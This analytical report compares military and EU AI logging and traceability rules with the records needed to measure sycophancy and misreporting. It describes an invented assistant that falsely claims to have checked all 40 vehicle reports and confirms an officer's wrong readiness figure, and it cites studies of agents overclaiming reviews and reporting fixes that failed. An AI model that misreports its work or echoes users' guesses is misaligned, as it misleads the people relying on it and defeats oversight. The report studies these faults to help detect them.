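# AI logging and traceability rules compared with what is needed to detect sycophancy and misreporting

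## How does an audit trail differ from a measurement of behaviour?

An audit trail is a time-ordered, protected set of records that lets an outsider reconstruct what someone did with a computer system and on whose authority. Computer security staff relied on audit trails long before language models. Governments and standards bodies now want comparable records from AI systems so that, when something goes wrong, investigators can find out what the system did and who is responsible. The US Department of Defense's AI principles and toolkit, the European Union's AI Act, and guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) all call for such records.

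Unlike an audit trail, a measurement of behaviour estimates a tendency, such as how often a model flatters its user or claims work it never did. Researchers put the model through many situations, often in pairs that differ by a single phrase, and count how it responds. Both audit trails and measurements draw on records of an AI system at work, and whether the same records can serve both depends on exactly what the system logs.

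### An invented example

In this invented example, a military logistics cell uses an AI assistant to summarise vehicle reports. One morning the folder holds 40 reports, one per vehicle, and 28 of them show a vehicle in working order, so readiness is 70 percent. The duty officer types, "I think we are at 90 percent, confirm?" The assistant opens 25 of the reports, then replies that it checked all 40 and that readiness is about 90 percent.

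Suppose also that 17 of the 25 opened reports show a working vehicle and 8 do not. Even if all 15 unopened reports described working vehicles, only 32 of the 40 vehicles, or 80 percent, would be ready. The assistant therefore already had enough evidence to rule out the officer's figure of 90 percent.

A staff that accepts the reply will base its plans on 36 vehicles when it has 28. Nobody is likely to recount, because the reply includes an assurance that the vehicles have already been counted. If the assistant does this routinely, officers will keep getting their own guesses back, presented as findings.

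### What the records hold

A log is a record of events that a system writes automatically while it runs. NIST's *Audit Trails*, an old chapter of the agency's computer security handbook, gives logging in, running a program and opening a file as examples of events. It recommends that each record specify when the event occurred, the user's ID, the program or command, and the result. A log line for the officer's exchange, in that style, might look like this:

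```
Dec 03 08:14:22 logcell2 readiness-assistant: user=officer17 model=3.1 action=summarise files=40 reply_chars=131 status=OK
```

Everything in the line is accurate. The folder held 40 files, version 3.1 produced a reply, and no error occurred. But the line does not contain the officer's "90 percent", the wording of the reply, or any sign that 15 reports stayed closed. One of NIST's samples, from a mail server, similarly records the sender, recipient, message size and delivery status but none of the message's text, which is enough for an administrator looking for a lost email.

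Logs can be more detailed than this. NIST's chapter lists the files a user accessed among the things a user audit trail can usually record, and a log with one line per opened report would contain 25 lines. A reader could compare 25 with 40, but would still need the text of the reply to know that the assistant had claimed anything about all 40. The chapter also distinguishes event logs from keystroke monitoring, which captures everything a person types and what the computer returns. The choice between recording that an event happened and recording its full content long predates chatbot monitoring, as do worries about keystroke monitoring being used to read users' email.

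To make an audit trail, someone has to put the logs in order, protect them and connect them to people. The *audit log* entry in NIST's security glossary covers only the basic element, a chronological record of system activities. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) also call for the trail to be tamper-evident, meaning that any later alteration shows. Their trail joins technical records (model versions, data, settings, test results) to approvals and waivers, so that an organisation can reconstruct "what changed, when, and who authorized it". Much of that history precedes the incident. For the logistics cell, it would include who approved the assistant for readiness summaries, when version 3.1 went live, and who last edited its standing instructions.

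Such records support traceability, which means that an investigator can follow an output or decision back to the data, model version, settings and people behind it. Definitions vary in scope. Azarang (2026), in *From Traceability to Justifiability*, quotes an international software standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207, which defines traceability as the "degree to which a relationship can be established" between entities such as requirements and system elements. A NIST design principle in the same paper concerns tracing an action to the person or organisation "on whose behalf the action is being taken". *Outlining Traceability* (2021) sets the most ambitious standard of the three, under which records should establish how a system worked, how its makers created it and for what purpose, in a way that explains why the system behaves as it does. This comes close to studying behaviour, but explaining why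 a system has a tendency does not measure how strong that tendency is.

The transcript is the fullest record of a single run, containing the whole sequence of instructions, messages, tool calls, tool results and outputs. A tool call is a model's request for other software to act, for example to open a file. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, separates the transcript from the outcome, which is the final state outside the model. If a booking agent says it has booked a flight, the transcript contains that statement, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. The UK AI Security Institute's *assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes the transcript as a kind of log, so what a record contains matters more than what it is called. A transcript of the officer's exchange would hold the officer's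 message, the 25 requests to open a file, the text of those 25 reports and the full reply, whereas the log above has one line for the exchange.

### Two faults in one reply

A model misreports when what it says about its work, findings or circumstances conflicts with what it did or with the evidence it had. The claim to have checked all 40 reports is a clear example, and similar claims occur in tests. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) asked twelve models to review collections of files, all small enough for the models to take in. It then compared each final reply with a record of which files' contents had reached the model. In 67.9 percent of runs, the model left at least one file unread. In 80.4 percent of those runs, the reply either claimed a full review or failed to disclose the gap.

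The researchers built demanding review tasks, so these rates should not be applied to office work in general. Their test was also lenient, since a single line from a file was enough for the file to count. Runs with a false claim of complete review missed more of the defects that the researchers had planted in the files (58.2 percent) than runs that touched every file (32.4 percent).

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined real sessions between software developers and coding assistants and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of 435 work reports (37.24 percent). This category is somewhat wider than misreporting because it includes claims that lack support but conflict with nothing. Most of the faulty claims classified in a separate set of cases overstated success. In one case, the assistant added code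 to repair a database and said the necessary tables would now exist. The assistant had made the edit, but the routine discarded every instruction it was supposed to run. The user discovered the failure only by restarting the server and seeing the same errors.

Neither study needed to establish why a model made a false claim. Smyth and colleagues state that their criterion involves no inference about intent. Comparing the statement with the record of the work is enough. By that test, the 90 percent readiness figure is also misreporting, because it conflicts with the reports the assistant had opened.

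The figure is also the officer's own, so the reply may be sycophantic. Sycophancy means shifting an answer toward what the user believes or wants when the evidence does not warrant it. Agreement alone does not qualify. If 36 vehicles had been in working order, "yes, about 90 percent" would have been the right reply. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) proposes that sycophancy requires three conditions: the user gives a cue, the reply moves toward it, and the reply becomes less grounded in evidence as a result. The readiness reply seems to meet all three, since the assistant adopted the number the officer offered and failed to account for eight broken vehicles.

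But "moves toward" implies a starting point, and the transcript contains only one answer. An assistant that is poor at arithmetic, or that rounds every readiness figure up, could have arrived at 90 percent without any prompting from the user. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), who propose a formal measure of sycophancy in *SWAY*, call it "a counterfactual phenomenon". On their view, calling a reply sycophantic is a causal claim that the same model, given the same content, would have answered differently had the user taken a different position. They add that it is rational for a model to revise its answer because of new evidence.

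The two accounts differ in practice. A human annotator can apply the rule of Li and colleagues to a single exchange, as the paper's 48-item pilot did, and the verdict will often be reasonable, but it remains a judgement that the reply looks like the product of the cue. Because the officer's case is invented, we can stipulate that the same assistant, asked "What is our readiness?" with no figure attached, would have answered about 70 percent. The reply to the officer is then both misreporting and sycophancy. An investigator with a real transcript cannot stipulate how the assistant would have answered without the cue.

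### What happened, and what would have happened

An accountability review starts from a particular event. In one scenario described by Ojewale and colleagues, a bank's chatbot steers a customer toward an unsuitable mortgage. The reviewers need to know which version of the model was serving that channel at the time, which prompt templates and settings were active, how the bank had configured the rollout, what approvals covered the deployment, and whether anyone had applied an emergency fix. In the logistics cell, reviewers would similarly ask which version replied at 08:14, under whose instructions, and who had authorised its use for readiness figures. These are questions about past facts that a complete audit trail records, and a single incident is enough reason to ask them.

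A disposition, which researchers also call a propensity, is what a model tends to do across a range of situations, including ones that did not occur. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes propensities from capabilities and gives sycophancy as an example of a propensity. More capability generally helps with a task, but a propensity can do harm when it is too strong or too weak. For example, too little risk aversion leads to recklessness and too much leads to paralysis. The paper therefore gives each test question a range of acceptable levels of the propensity, and estimates a model's level from its successes and failures over many questions.

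*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) informally distinguishes a system's capabilities, which are what it can do, from its propensities, which are what it tends to do. The logistics assistant could presumably have opened 40 reports, but the staff would like to know whether it usually does. The released battery has 8,376 test items for 28 propensities, or about 300 for each, while the officer's exchange is equivalent to one item.

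A model's output varies from run to run, so Anthropic's guide recommends several trials of the same task. Suppose an assistant falsely claims a full review in one run out of four. The chance that three runs in a row contain no false claim is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or about 42 percent, so three clean transcripts would be weak evidence of honesty. One transcript with a false claim would prove that the behaviour can happen but would be little help in estimating how often it does.

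Audit trails and measurements of behaviour partly overlap, because some accountability reviews include questions of frequency. In another scenario from Ojewale and colleagues, a health system investigates an assistant that drafts visit notes, and the reviewers want to know how often clinicians accepted its suggestions with minimal edits. Yang and colleagues also got their 37.24 percent from records of ordinary use. With enough transcripts, one can count false claims. It is harder to determine from ordinary records what the model would have answered if the user had said something else, because each officer asked the question in only one way.

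*This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) shows how much a question's wording can affect whether a model agrees with the user. It tested 106 models on 20 personal decisions, such as what to name a cat. Each question came in several forms and favoured each option in turn, so that a model's own preference cancelled out. When the user claimed to have settled on an option and then asked whether it was the better choice, agreement was on average 24 points higher than with a neutral question, and it rose in 105 of the 106 models. Turning the neutral question into a statement ending in "right?" lowered agreement by 7.1 points on average, and replacing "right?" with "maybe?" raised it by 27.3 points.

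The officer's message combines a tentative opinion ("I think") with a request to confirm, so these results do not show which way it would push a given model. Also, unlike vehicle readiness, cat names have no correct answer. But a difference of a word or two was enough to make the same model look compliant or resistant, so an investigator cannot assess the effect of the officer's wording from a log that omits the exact words.

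*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports tests of 102 models from 17 companies on 30 decision tasks, with the user leaning one way in half of the messages and the other way in the rest. Every model gave more considerations in favour of the user's leaning than against it, and newer models showed no trend toward more sycophancy. An investigator who knew this would have good reason to wonder whether the officer's guess produced the 90 percent figure. To find out, someone would have to ask the same version of the assistant the same question more than once, with the same 40 reports but without the guess.

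## What do the Pentagon's AI principles and toolkit ask to be recorded?

In February 2020 the US Department of Defense (DoD) adopted five ethical principles for AI: responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The "traceable" principle is the most relevant to record-keeping. As worded in *DAGR, SHIELD, and the DoD Responsible AI Toolkit*, a set of official slides (Johnson and Hanna, 2024), it commits DoD to developing and deploying AI so that relevant staff have "an appropriate understanding of the technology, development processes, and operational methods". This includes having "transparent and auditable methodologies, data sources, and design procedure and documentation".

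The principle is mainly about what people understand. It requires methods, data sources, design procedure and documentation to be auditable, and most of these exist before anyone uses the system. In the invented logistics cell, the staff could satisfy the principle with a description of the assistant, a list of the data behind it and a file on how the contractor built it, all prepared before the duty officer typed "I think we are at 90 percent, confirm?"

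"Operational methods" is the vaguest phrase, and a generous reader could take it to cover how officers question the assistant and what they do with its replies. But people can understand a method of use without a record of each use. The word "including" leaves the list open, so keeping full transcripts would be in the spirit of the principle, though its wording does not require them.

Elsewhere in the slides, Johnson and Hanna also use "traceability" to mean documentation. They say documentation tools make data sources, model limitations and efforts to reduce risk traceable. Their examples include analyses of possible harms, data cards and model cards (short, standard descriptions of a dataset or a model). They also list "traceable" as a design goal for DoD's own toolkit, meaning that a project can show that it aligns with the ethical principles. An investigator would need a different kind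 of record to find out where the officer's 90 percent came from.

The "reliable" and "governable" principles deal more directly with how a system behaves. A reliable system must be tested for safety, security and effectiveness within its defined uses, throughout its life. A governable system must allow DoD to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to switch off deployed systems "that demonstrate unintended behavior". If a readiness assistant repeated officers' guesses back to them, that would presumably be unintended. Someone would have to see the questions and replies to detect it, so "governable" offers a better argument for keeping them than "traceable" does. But the principle does not specify how DoD should detect such behaviour.

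### The Responsible AI Toolkit and SHIELD

In 2022, Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks signed a strategy for putting the principles into practice. Its centrepiece is the Responsible AI Toolkit, which DoD's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) issued in September 2023. According to CDAO's *RAI Toolkit Executive Summary*, the toolkit draws on sources including earlier guidelines from the Defense Innovation Unit, an IEEE standard on ethical concerns in system design, and NIST's risk management framework for AI.

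The toolkit is a website with a long questionnaire. The questions follow a project through seven stages, from intake to use, and labels show which roles should answer each one. The site also links to more than 70 tools, most of them open-source. An assessment called SHIELD takes its name from the first letters of the six activities a team must carry out: set foundations, hone how it puts concepts into practice, improve and innovate, evaluate the project's status, log for traceability, and detect problems through continuous monitoring.

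A team doing a SHIELD assessment writes Statements of Concern, which are short factual statements of a project's risks, and updates them as the project develops. For the logistics assistant, one might read, "The assistant may confirm an officer's estimate without checking it." That statement would help later investigators by showing that the staff had foreseen the fault, but the team could write it only if they had thought of the risk.

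A companion document, the Defense AI Guide on Risk (DAGR), is supposed to help with this. As Johnson and Hanna outline it, DAGR sorts risks under broad headings. One set is social, technological, operational, political, economic and sustainability, and another is data, infrastructure, security, accountability, resources and model operations. Neither sycophancy nor deception has its own heading, and both would probably go under "model operations" with many other model failures.

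### What stands under the LOG label

*SHIELD Integration & Deployment* is the part of CDAO's questionnaire for systems about to enter service. Its "Log for Traceability" (LOG) label covers incident response and a mix of questions on auditing, dashboards and security, although the name sounds like an instruction to keep logs.

On incident response, CDAO asks whether the team has set up a portal for flagging concerns and what protections whistleblowers have. Where appropriate, the team should give affected people a way to seek redress. CDAO also asks whether an incident reporting process exists. Part of that question is "Are system failures appropriately logged and flagged?" The team should also establish a procedure for analysing the root causes of failures.

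The rest of the label concerns oversight. The team should establish auditing procedures or other oversight for the whole system, its components (sensors, data, model and infrastructure) and its operational users. It should also build dashboards for senior leaders and check that it has the necessary security approvals.

Of these items, only the question about system failures mentions logging. It describes event-triggered logging, which records only when a defined event occurs, such as an error, an alert or a human intervention. The officer's exchange contained no such event. The assistant opened some files, wrote a reply and returned a status of OK. The exchange would enter the incident process only if someone discovered that the reply was wrong and reported it. This is especially unlikely with sycophancy, because the person best placed to complain received the answer they expected.

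If a mechanic noticed the discrepancy a week later and filed a report, a root-cause analysis would need the transcript. The LOG questions neither require a transcript nor specify how long a unit should keep it. The word "appropriately" leaves the decision to the team. A hurried team could answer yes because it has an error log, even if more careful thought would have led it to conclude that it needed transcripts.

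The auditing item is broader, because an audit doesn't have to wait for a failure. Auditors could sample ordinary exchanges every month and compare the replies with the vehicle reports. They could also audit the officer by checking who logged in and whether that person was entitled to the data. Both audits could use the same transcripts, if the unit had kept any. CDAO asks for an auditing procedure but doesn't specify what evidence it should use.

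A dashboard has the same gaps as the data behind it. If the cell's dashboard counted reported incidents, a flattering assistant that nobody complained about would appear to have no problems.

### Records in other parts of the questionnaire

Some of the more useful records appear under other labels. CDAO's *SHIELD Development/Acquisition*, which covers building or buying a system, asks whether the acquisition requirements address access for model auditing. A unit that buys an assistant may have no right to inspect it later unless the contract provides one. CDAO also asks whether the buyer and supplier have agreed who is accountable if the system goes wrong in use, and whether they have budgeted for continuous monitoring and routine audits.

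The same stage includes a traceability matrix that tracks model versions and their validation and verification results. For the logistics cell, the matrix would show which tests version 3.1 had passed before it went live. It is also the natural place for a sycophancy score, though it would have one only if someone had tested for sycophancy. With that score, an investigator could take the version number from an ordinary log and look up how sycophantic that version tends to be.

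CDAO also asks whether the system's output automatically includes an explanation of its decision or behaviour. With a language model, that explanation is likely to be more text from the same model. The readiness assistant gave a kind of explanation when it said it had checked all 40 reports, but that claim was false. Keeping the explanation would preserve the false claim, which an investigator would want, but the investigator would also need a separate record of which files the assistant had opened.

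CDAO's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle* lists testing questions on performance, safety, maintainability, suitability, security and whether people can understand the outputs. Teams should also test robustness against perturbations, adversarial attacks, drift and human error. In a perturbation test, the tester changes the input slightly and checks whether the output changes when it should not. Adding "I think we are at 90 percent" to a neutral question would be such a perturbation, much like the wording changes Parikh tried on 106 models. A team could therefore test for sycophancy under this heading, but nothing in the list would lead it to do so. The questions also don't cover keeping the exchanges that the tests produce.

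CDAO's *RAI Toolkit* asks teams to continuously monitor a system in use for drift, changes in operating conditions, misuse, and human error or loss of skill. It also asks them to confirm that they can detect unintended consequences and can roll back or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. Monitoring for drift would not catch a model that has flattered its users since its first day, because drift means change over time.

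Teams should also keep collecting measures of trust and assurance. In the development stage, CDAO refers to the "justified confidence" of operational users. The word "justified" matters because an officer whose estimates the assistant always confirms may well report high confidence in it. Someone would have to recount the vehicles to find out whether that confidence is justified.

Finally, CDAO asks teams to describe how they plan to add near misses to a shared incident repository, so that other projects can learn from them. If ten units each reported that an assistant had falsely claimed to have done a full review, someone might notice a pattern that no single unit could see. They could not calculate how often assistants make such claims, because the repository would not show how many exchanges went well.

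### The version for generative AI

The 2023 questionnaire covers all kinds of AI, including drone swarms. In July 2024, CDAO issued a memo of guidelines and guardrails for generative AI. That December, it publicly launched a second toolkit to put the memo into practice (CDAO, *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo*, 2024).

Several items in the GenAI Toolkit deal with the output a model gives its users. The table lists the relevant ones and how each could help an inquiry into the officer's exchange.

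| Item | Subject | Possible contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1.3b | Traceability matrix | Which tests version 3.1 had passed |
| 4.1.5b | Archived explanations and behaviours | The claim to have checked all 40 reports, if the archive covers everyday use |
| 4.1.9 and 5.1.8 | Systematic misrepresentations | Whether the assistant often overstates its checking |
| 6.4.1 | Auditing | A routine comparison of replies with vehicle reports |
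| 6.4.2 | Counterfactual explanations and chain-of-thought traces | What the reply might have been without the officer's guess, and what the assistant wrote while working |
| 7.1 | Monitoring | Changes in behaviour after the assistant enters service |
| 7.2.2 | Unwanted patterns in responses | Whether replies tend to match officers' guesses |

This is a clear improvement on logging system failures. A team would need to collect many exchanges to look for "systematic" misrepresentations and "patterns" in responses, because both are tendencies. An archive of behaviours would be close to a store of transcripts if it held full exchanges from daily use.

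The item on counterfactual explanations bears directly on sycophancy. A counterfactual explanation describes how an output would have differed if the input had been different, for instance if the officer had not mentioned 90 percent. If the assistant writes the explanation, it is one more statement by the model about itself and may be wrong. Asking the question again without the officer's guess would be better evidence. Chain-of-thought traces are of limited practical use because vendors may withhold or summarise them.

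Teams can also skip much of either toolkit's detail. Johnson and Hanna acknowledge that existing assessment processes can overwhelm a small team, and the toolkit has a "Gate" filter that hides every question without a [GATE] tag. On a help page, CDAO describes the tagged questions as "the most critical items". A team using the filter could therefore miss even a well-written question about misrepresentation or archiving if it lacks the tag.

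According to the same help page, the web app does not store users' responses, so a team has to export its answers and keep the file. On the toolkit's current home page, CDAO calls it a "self-assessment tool" and recommends creating an account to save projects, so a record of the assessment still survives only if the team saves it.

### Voluntary guidance and the 2026 strategy

CDAO has described the Responsible AI Toolkit as "a voluntary process", so ignoring the LOG questions breaks no rule. The ethical principles carry more weight. CDAO states on its official *Responsible AI* page that DoD does not develop or deploy AI unless it is aligned with them. But a system can be aligned with the "traceable" principle, as DoD worded it, without keeping any record of its conversations.

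In January 2026, the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, adopted a new AI strategy in a memo from Secretary Pete Hegseth (Department of War, 2026). The memo sets up seven "Pace-Setting Projects", one of which is to give three million civilian and military personnel access to leading commercial models. It also calls for removing obstacles to rapid fielding, including those in testing and certification. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

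The memo does not mention logging, traceability or the 2020 principles. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) noted the absence of the ethics principles, and that the memo does not explicitly rescind the department's preference for meaningful human control. The memo does not rescind the principles either, but it orders CDAO to bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with it and creates a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. Recording practices based only on guidance therefore have little protection.

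CDAO's official page nevertheless still presented the principles and both toolkits in September 2026. The toolkit's home page is now titled "Reliable Artificial Intelligence (RAI) Toolkit", with "Reliable" replacing "Responsible", but it still refers to the DoD AI Ethical Principles. Most plausibly, the principles and toolkits remain available as guidance while the department's leadership prioritizes speed.

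The memo's passage on "objectivity" could matter more for sycophancy than its omission of logging. Hegseth objects to ideological "tuning" that interferes with a model's ability to give "objectively truthful responses to user prompts", and gave CDAO 90 days to establish benchmarks for objectivity as a primary criterion for buying models. An assistant that answers 90 percent when the reports in front of it rule that figure out is not being objectively truthful. But Hegseth is objecting to influence from a model's developers, whereas sycophancy is influence from its user. A benchmark that asked each question once, in neutral words, could give full marks to a model that adopts an officer's guess as soon as it hears one. Repeating each question with the user leaning first one way and then the other would catch this.

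The memo will also lead to new records, because Hegseth wants metrics of AI usage and mission impact to guide most decisions about future funding. Usage is easy to count, but it may rise if officers like an assistant that agrees with them. Only a good measure of mission impact would show the harm from that agreement.

Hegseth has also instructed the department to put the latest models in service within 30 days of their public release. Courtney (2026), a Navy engineering officer, reports in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* that security authorisation routinely takes three to six months or longer in all three services. If the department does reach 30 days, units will replace their models often, and a sycophancy score for version 3.1 will be of little use in judging its successor. Every log line would then need an exact version number, since an investigator could not otherwise tell which model gave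 a reply.

### Binding rules on security, testing and weapons

DoD's most developed compulsory rules that produce records of AI systems are its cybersecurity rules. The *Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (DoD, 2025) explains how to apply these rules to AI. The guide is advisory, and system owners choose which of its suggested controls are appropriate and feasible. But it is based on binding instructions, which require every DoD system to have a valid authorisation before it operates and make cybersecurity monitoring mandatory. An official may accept the risk of leaving an AI system unmonitored, but must document and justify that decision.

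For AI development, the guide recommends controls on event logging, the content of audit records, time stamps and the protection of audit information, both for the model and for the infrastructure that hosts it. The closest control to keeping a transcript is "session audit", which covers recording or viewing what happens during a user's session, but the guide lists it only for the infrastructure.

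These controls are meant to protect information from unauthorised access, disclosure or alteration. The guide lists 23 threats to deployed systems, such as model theft, floods of junk data and injection attacks. It does not list a model misinforming an authorised user. Tampering with the readiness assistant might well leave evidence in security logs, but the assistant's false claim to have read 40 reports would not look like an attack.

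According to the guide, monitoring should detect "deviations from expected, trained behavior". Such monitoring would miss a tendency that a model acquired in training. If the assistant learned in training to agree with its users, agreeing with the officer is trained behaviour, and the monitor would have no deviation to flag.

The guide also states that it does not set expectations for how well AI systems perform, and it refers readers to the Responsible AI Toolkit for those. The compulsory security rules therefore leave the quality of a model's answers to be assessed through a voluntary questionnaire.

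The security rules are more helpful for traceability. The guide calls for the system's authorisation file to include a model's source, training background, scan results and cybersecurity test results. An investigator could use that file to find out where version 3.1 came from and what security checks it had passed. Adding a model to an approved system does not usually require a new authorisation, but the cybersecurity team must still assess the model and document the result.

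DoD Manual 5000.101 (DoD, 2024), which took effect in December 2024, assigns responsibilities and sets procedures for operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. According to Courtney, the manual requires government test data to be independent of the contractor's training data, so that a model cannot do well merely because it has seen the questions before. A sycophancy test would need the same protection. Courtney adds that the manual uses data cards to document datasets, but that no binding standard governs how testers structure them. These test and dataset records would not contain the officer's exchange.

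DoD's *DTE of AS Guidebook* (2025), which covers the earlier, developmental testing of autonomous systems, lists "cognitive instrumentation" among its methods, along with continuous and adversarial testing. The name suggests recording how a system reaches its decisions as well as what it does. For the readiness assistant, that might mean recording which reports it took into account. This too is guidance for testers and does not require units in the field to keep such records.

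DoD Directive 3000.09, on autonomous weapons, gives the ethical principles more force. It requires a senior review before formal development of such a weapon and another before fielding, and Johnson and Hanna link these reviews to demonstrating consistency with the principles. CDAO's toolkit quotes a further provision that requires new reviews for a variant of an approved weapon if changes to its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures take it outside the scope of the earlier approval. These reviews should leave a good record of who approved what, but a readiness assistant would not go through them because it is not a weapon.

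Congress added requirements in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, signed on 18 December 2025. According to Courtney's summary, section 1512 gives the department 180 days to write a policy on the cybersecurity and governance of AI. The policy must address threats including tampering, data leakage, jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its restrictions) and prompt injection (hiding instructions in material that a model reads). Section 1513 requires a security framework that extends the department's existing ones. Courtney's summary does not include a duty to log what AI systems tell their users.

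Section 1533 has more potential. It requires a cross-functional team, to be formed by June 2026, to develop a department-wide framework for assessing AI models, with performance standards, testing procedures, security requirements and principles for ethical use. Because this requirement is statutory, the board that Hegseth created cannot waive it. If the testing procedures required asking each question once with a user's guess and once without, DoD would learn more about sycophancy than from a complete set of answers to the LOG questions.

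## What must high-risk systems log under the EU AI Act?

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires record-keeping for AI systems it classes as high-risk. A system can be high-risk because it is used in a sensitive area listed in Annex III, such as employment, education, essential services or law enforcement. It can also be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as a medical device. The main logging rule, Article 12, has three short paragraphs and will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Even then, it would not cover the duty officer's assistant, because the Act excludes military systems.

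### The military exclusion

Article 2(3) excludes AI systems from the Act "where and in so far" as they are marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a contractor runs them. This wording comes from the law firm Osborne Clarke's text of the amended Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The article also excludes systems that have not been marketed or put into service in the EU, if their output is used there exclusively for those purposes. Both an American logistics cell in Germany and a German one would be outside the Act.

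Under Recital 24 of the Act, a system supplied for both military and civilian purposes is within scope, so its provider must comply. (The provider is the party that supplies an AI system under its own name, and the deployer is the party that uses it under its own authority.) If a contractor sold the readiness assistant to ambulance services as well as to the army, it would have to build in any logging the Act requires for the civilian customers. The army might well get the same logging, since a separate version would cost extra. But the Act does not bind armed forces in military use, so nobody could use it to make the army switch the logging on or keep the logs. Armed forces can still use the Act as a model for designing logs.

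To test how good a model it is, suppose a public ambulance service buys the same assistant. The service has 40 ambulances, 28 of them in working order. A dispatch supervisor types the same question the officer asked, including the guess of 90 percent, and gets the same answer. Annex III includes systems intended for dispatching emergency services, so the assistant would probably be high-risk if its provider intended it for that use. Article 6 exempts some systems that only prepare material for a human decision, and the provider might claim that exemption. This example assumes that the exemption does not apply.

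### What Article 12 requires

Paragraph 1, as given on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over their lifetime. The provider must design the system to meet this requirement before selling it. A system that can record only during a pilot phase does not comply. Taken alone, paragraph 1 concerns what the system can record, and the Act does not define "event".

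Paragraph 2 requires that the system be able to record events relevant to three purposes: identifying situations that may lead to a risk or to a "substantial modification", helping the provider monitor the system after sale, and helping the deployer monitor it in use. The aim is a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose of the system", so a dispatch assistant should need fuller logs than a less critical tool.

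Under Article 79(1), "risk" here covers only risks to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. A supervisor who believes that 36 ambulances are ready when only 28 are may promise ambulances that aren't available, and a patient could die waiting. The false reply could therefore well be a situation that may lead to a risk. The same fault in a florist's delivery assistant would be annoying but probably wouldn't count.

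A substantial modification is a change made after release that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Replacing version 3.1 with a very different model could qualify. An investigator would need at least the version number and the date of the switch to identify such a change from the logs.

Paragraph 2 does not mention prompts, replies, tool calls or files. The provider has to decide which events are relevant to the three purposes, and most of the uncertainty about Article 12 comes from that decision.

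Paragraph 3 does contain a list, but it applies only to remote biometric identification, such as comparing the faces in a crowd with a watchlist. For these systems, the logs must at a minimum cover:

- the start and end of each period of use;
- the reference database against which the system checked the input;
- the input data "for which the search has led to a match";
- the identity of the people who verified the results.

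The third item leaves out most of the input, so nobody could use the minimum log to work out how often a system misses someone. Say a camera system compares 10,000 faces with a watchlist and reports 12 matches. The minimum log would hold the 12 images that matched, so an investigator could check whether the system had picked out the wrong people. If the system missed a wanted person, their image would be among the other 9,988, which the provider need not log. One argument for this limit is privacy, since few people would want the police to store the face of every passer-by.

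A similar rule for the dispatch assistant might require keeping the full exchange whenever the assistant confirms a user's figure. That would preserve the 90 percent reply, but not the exchanges in which the assistant corrected a supervisor, which an investigator would need for comparison.

The fourth item would transfer better. Article 14(5) requires at least two competent people to verify a biometric identification before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions, and the log must identify them. If the ambulance service had to record who had checked each readiness figure, the empty field beside "90 percent" would show that the figure had no recorded check.

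### Keeping the logs and using them

Article 19 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk systems to keep the logs those systems generate automatically, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. Both must keep the logs for a period appropriate to the system's intended purpose, and for at least six months unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. The Act mentions data protection law in particular, which may require earlier deletion.

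Each party has to keep only the logs under its control. If the assistant runs on the provider's servers, the ambulance service may have only its own login records, and its investigators will depend on the provider. The provider may never see the logs if the assistant runs on the ambulance service's own machines.

Six months is also a fairly short time in which to discover a fault that pleases users. A provider that kept logs for only the minimum period could delete the record of a reply given on 3 December in early June. If the service discovered in September that its readiness figures had been wrong all year, the winter's records would be gone. The retention duty covers only what a provider logs, so a provider that records only the time, user, version and status of each exchange has to keep only those details.

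Article 26(5) requires deployers to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions for use. A deployer with reason to think the system may present a risk must tell the provider and the market surveillance authority (the national regulator) and stop using it. Under Article 13, the instructions should also describe, where relevant, how deployers can collect, store and interpret the logs. The ambulance service would therefore be watching mainly for problems the provider had thought to mention. If the instructions included a line such as "compare a sample of replies with the vehicle reports each month", someone would be much more likely to notice the supervisor's false figure.

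Article 72 requires the provider to run a post-market monitoring system, in proportion to the risks, and to "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse relevant data" on the AI system's performance throughout its lifetime. The data should let the provider judge whether the AI system still meets the Act's requirements, including an appropriate level of accuracy. The Act defines performance as the ability of a system to achieve its intended purpose. By that definition, an assistant meant to report how many ambulances are ready performs badly if it repeats the supervisor's guess, even if it has no technical faults.

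Article 72 is the Act's best basis for finding sycophancy and misreporting in use, because it concerns how well the system performs. But providers may use data supplied by deployers or gathered from other sources, so they could rely on customer surveys and complaint counts without reading any conversations.

Regulators have some powers to go further. Under the Council of the European Union's text of the 2026 amendments, the European Commission's AI Office oversees most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. It can order a company to give it access to such a system and to keep all data and documents the Office considers necessary for assessing compliance. A retention order could prevent logs from being deleted at six months, but it could not recover a prompt that the system never recorded. Access might be more useful, because officials could ask the system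 the supervisor's question again without the guess, provided the same version was still running.

### When the duties begin

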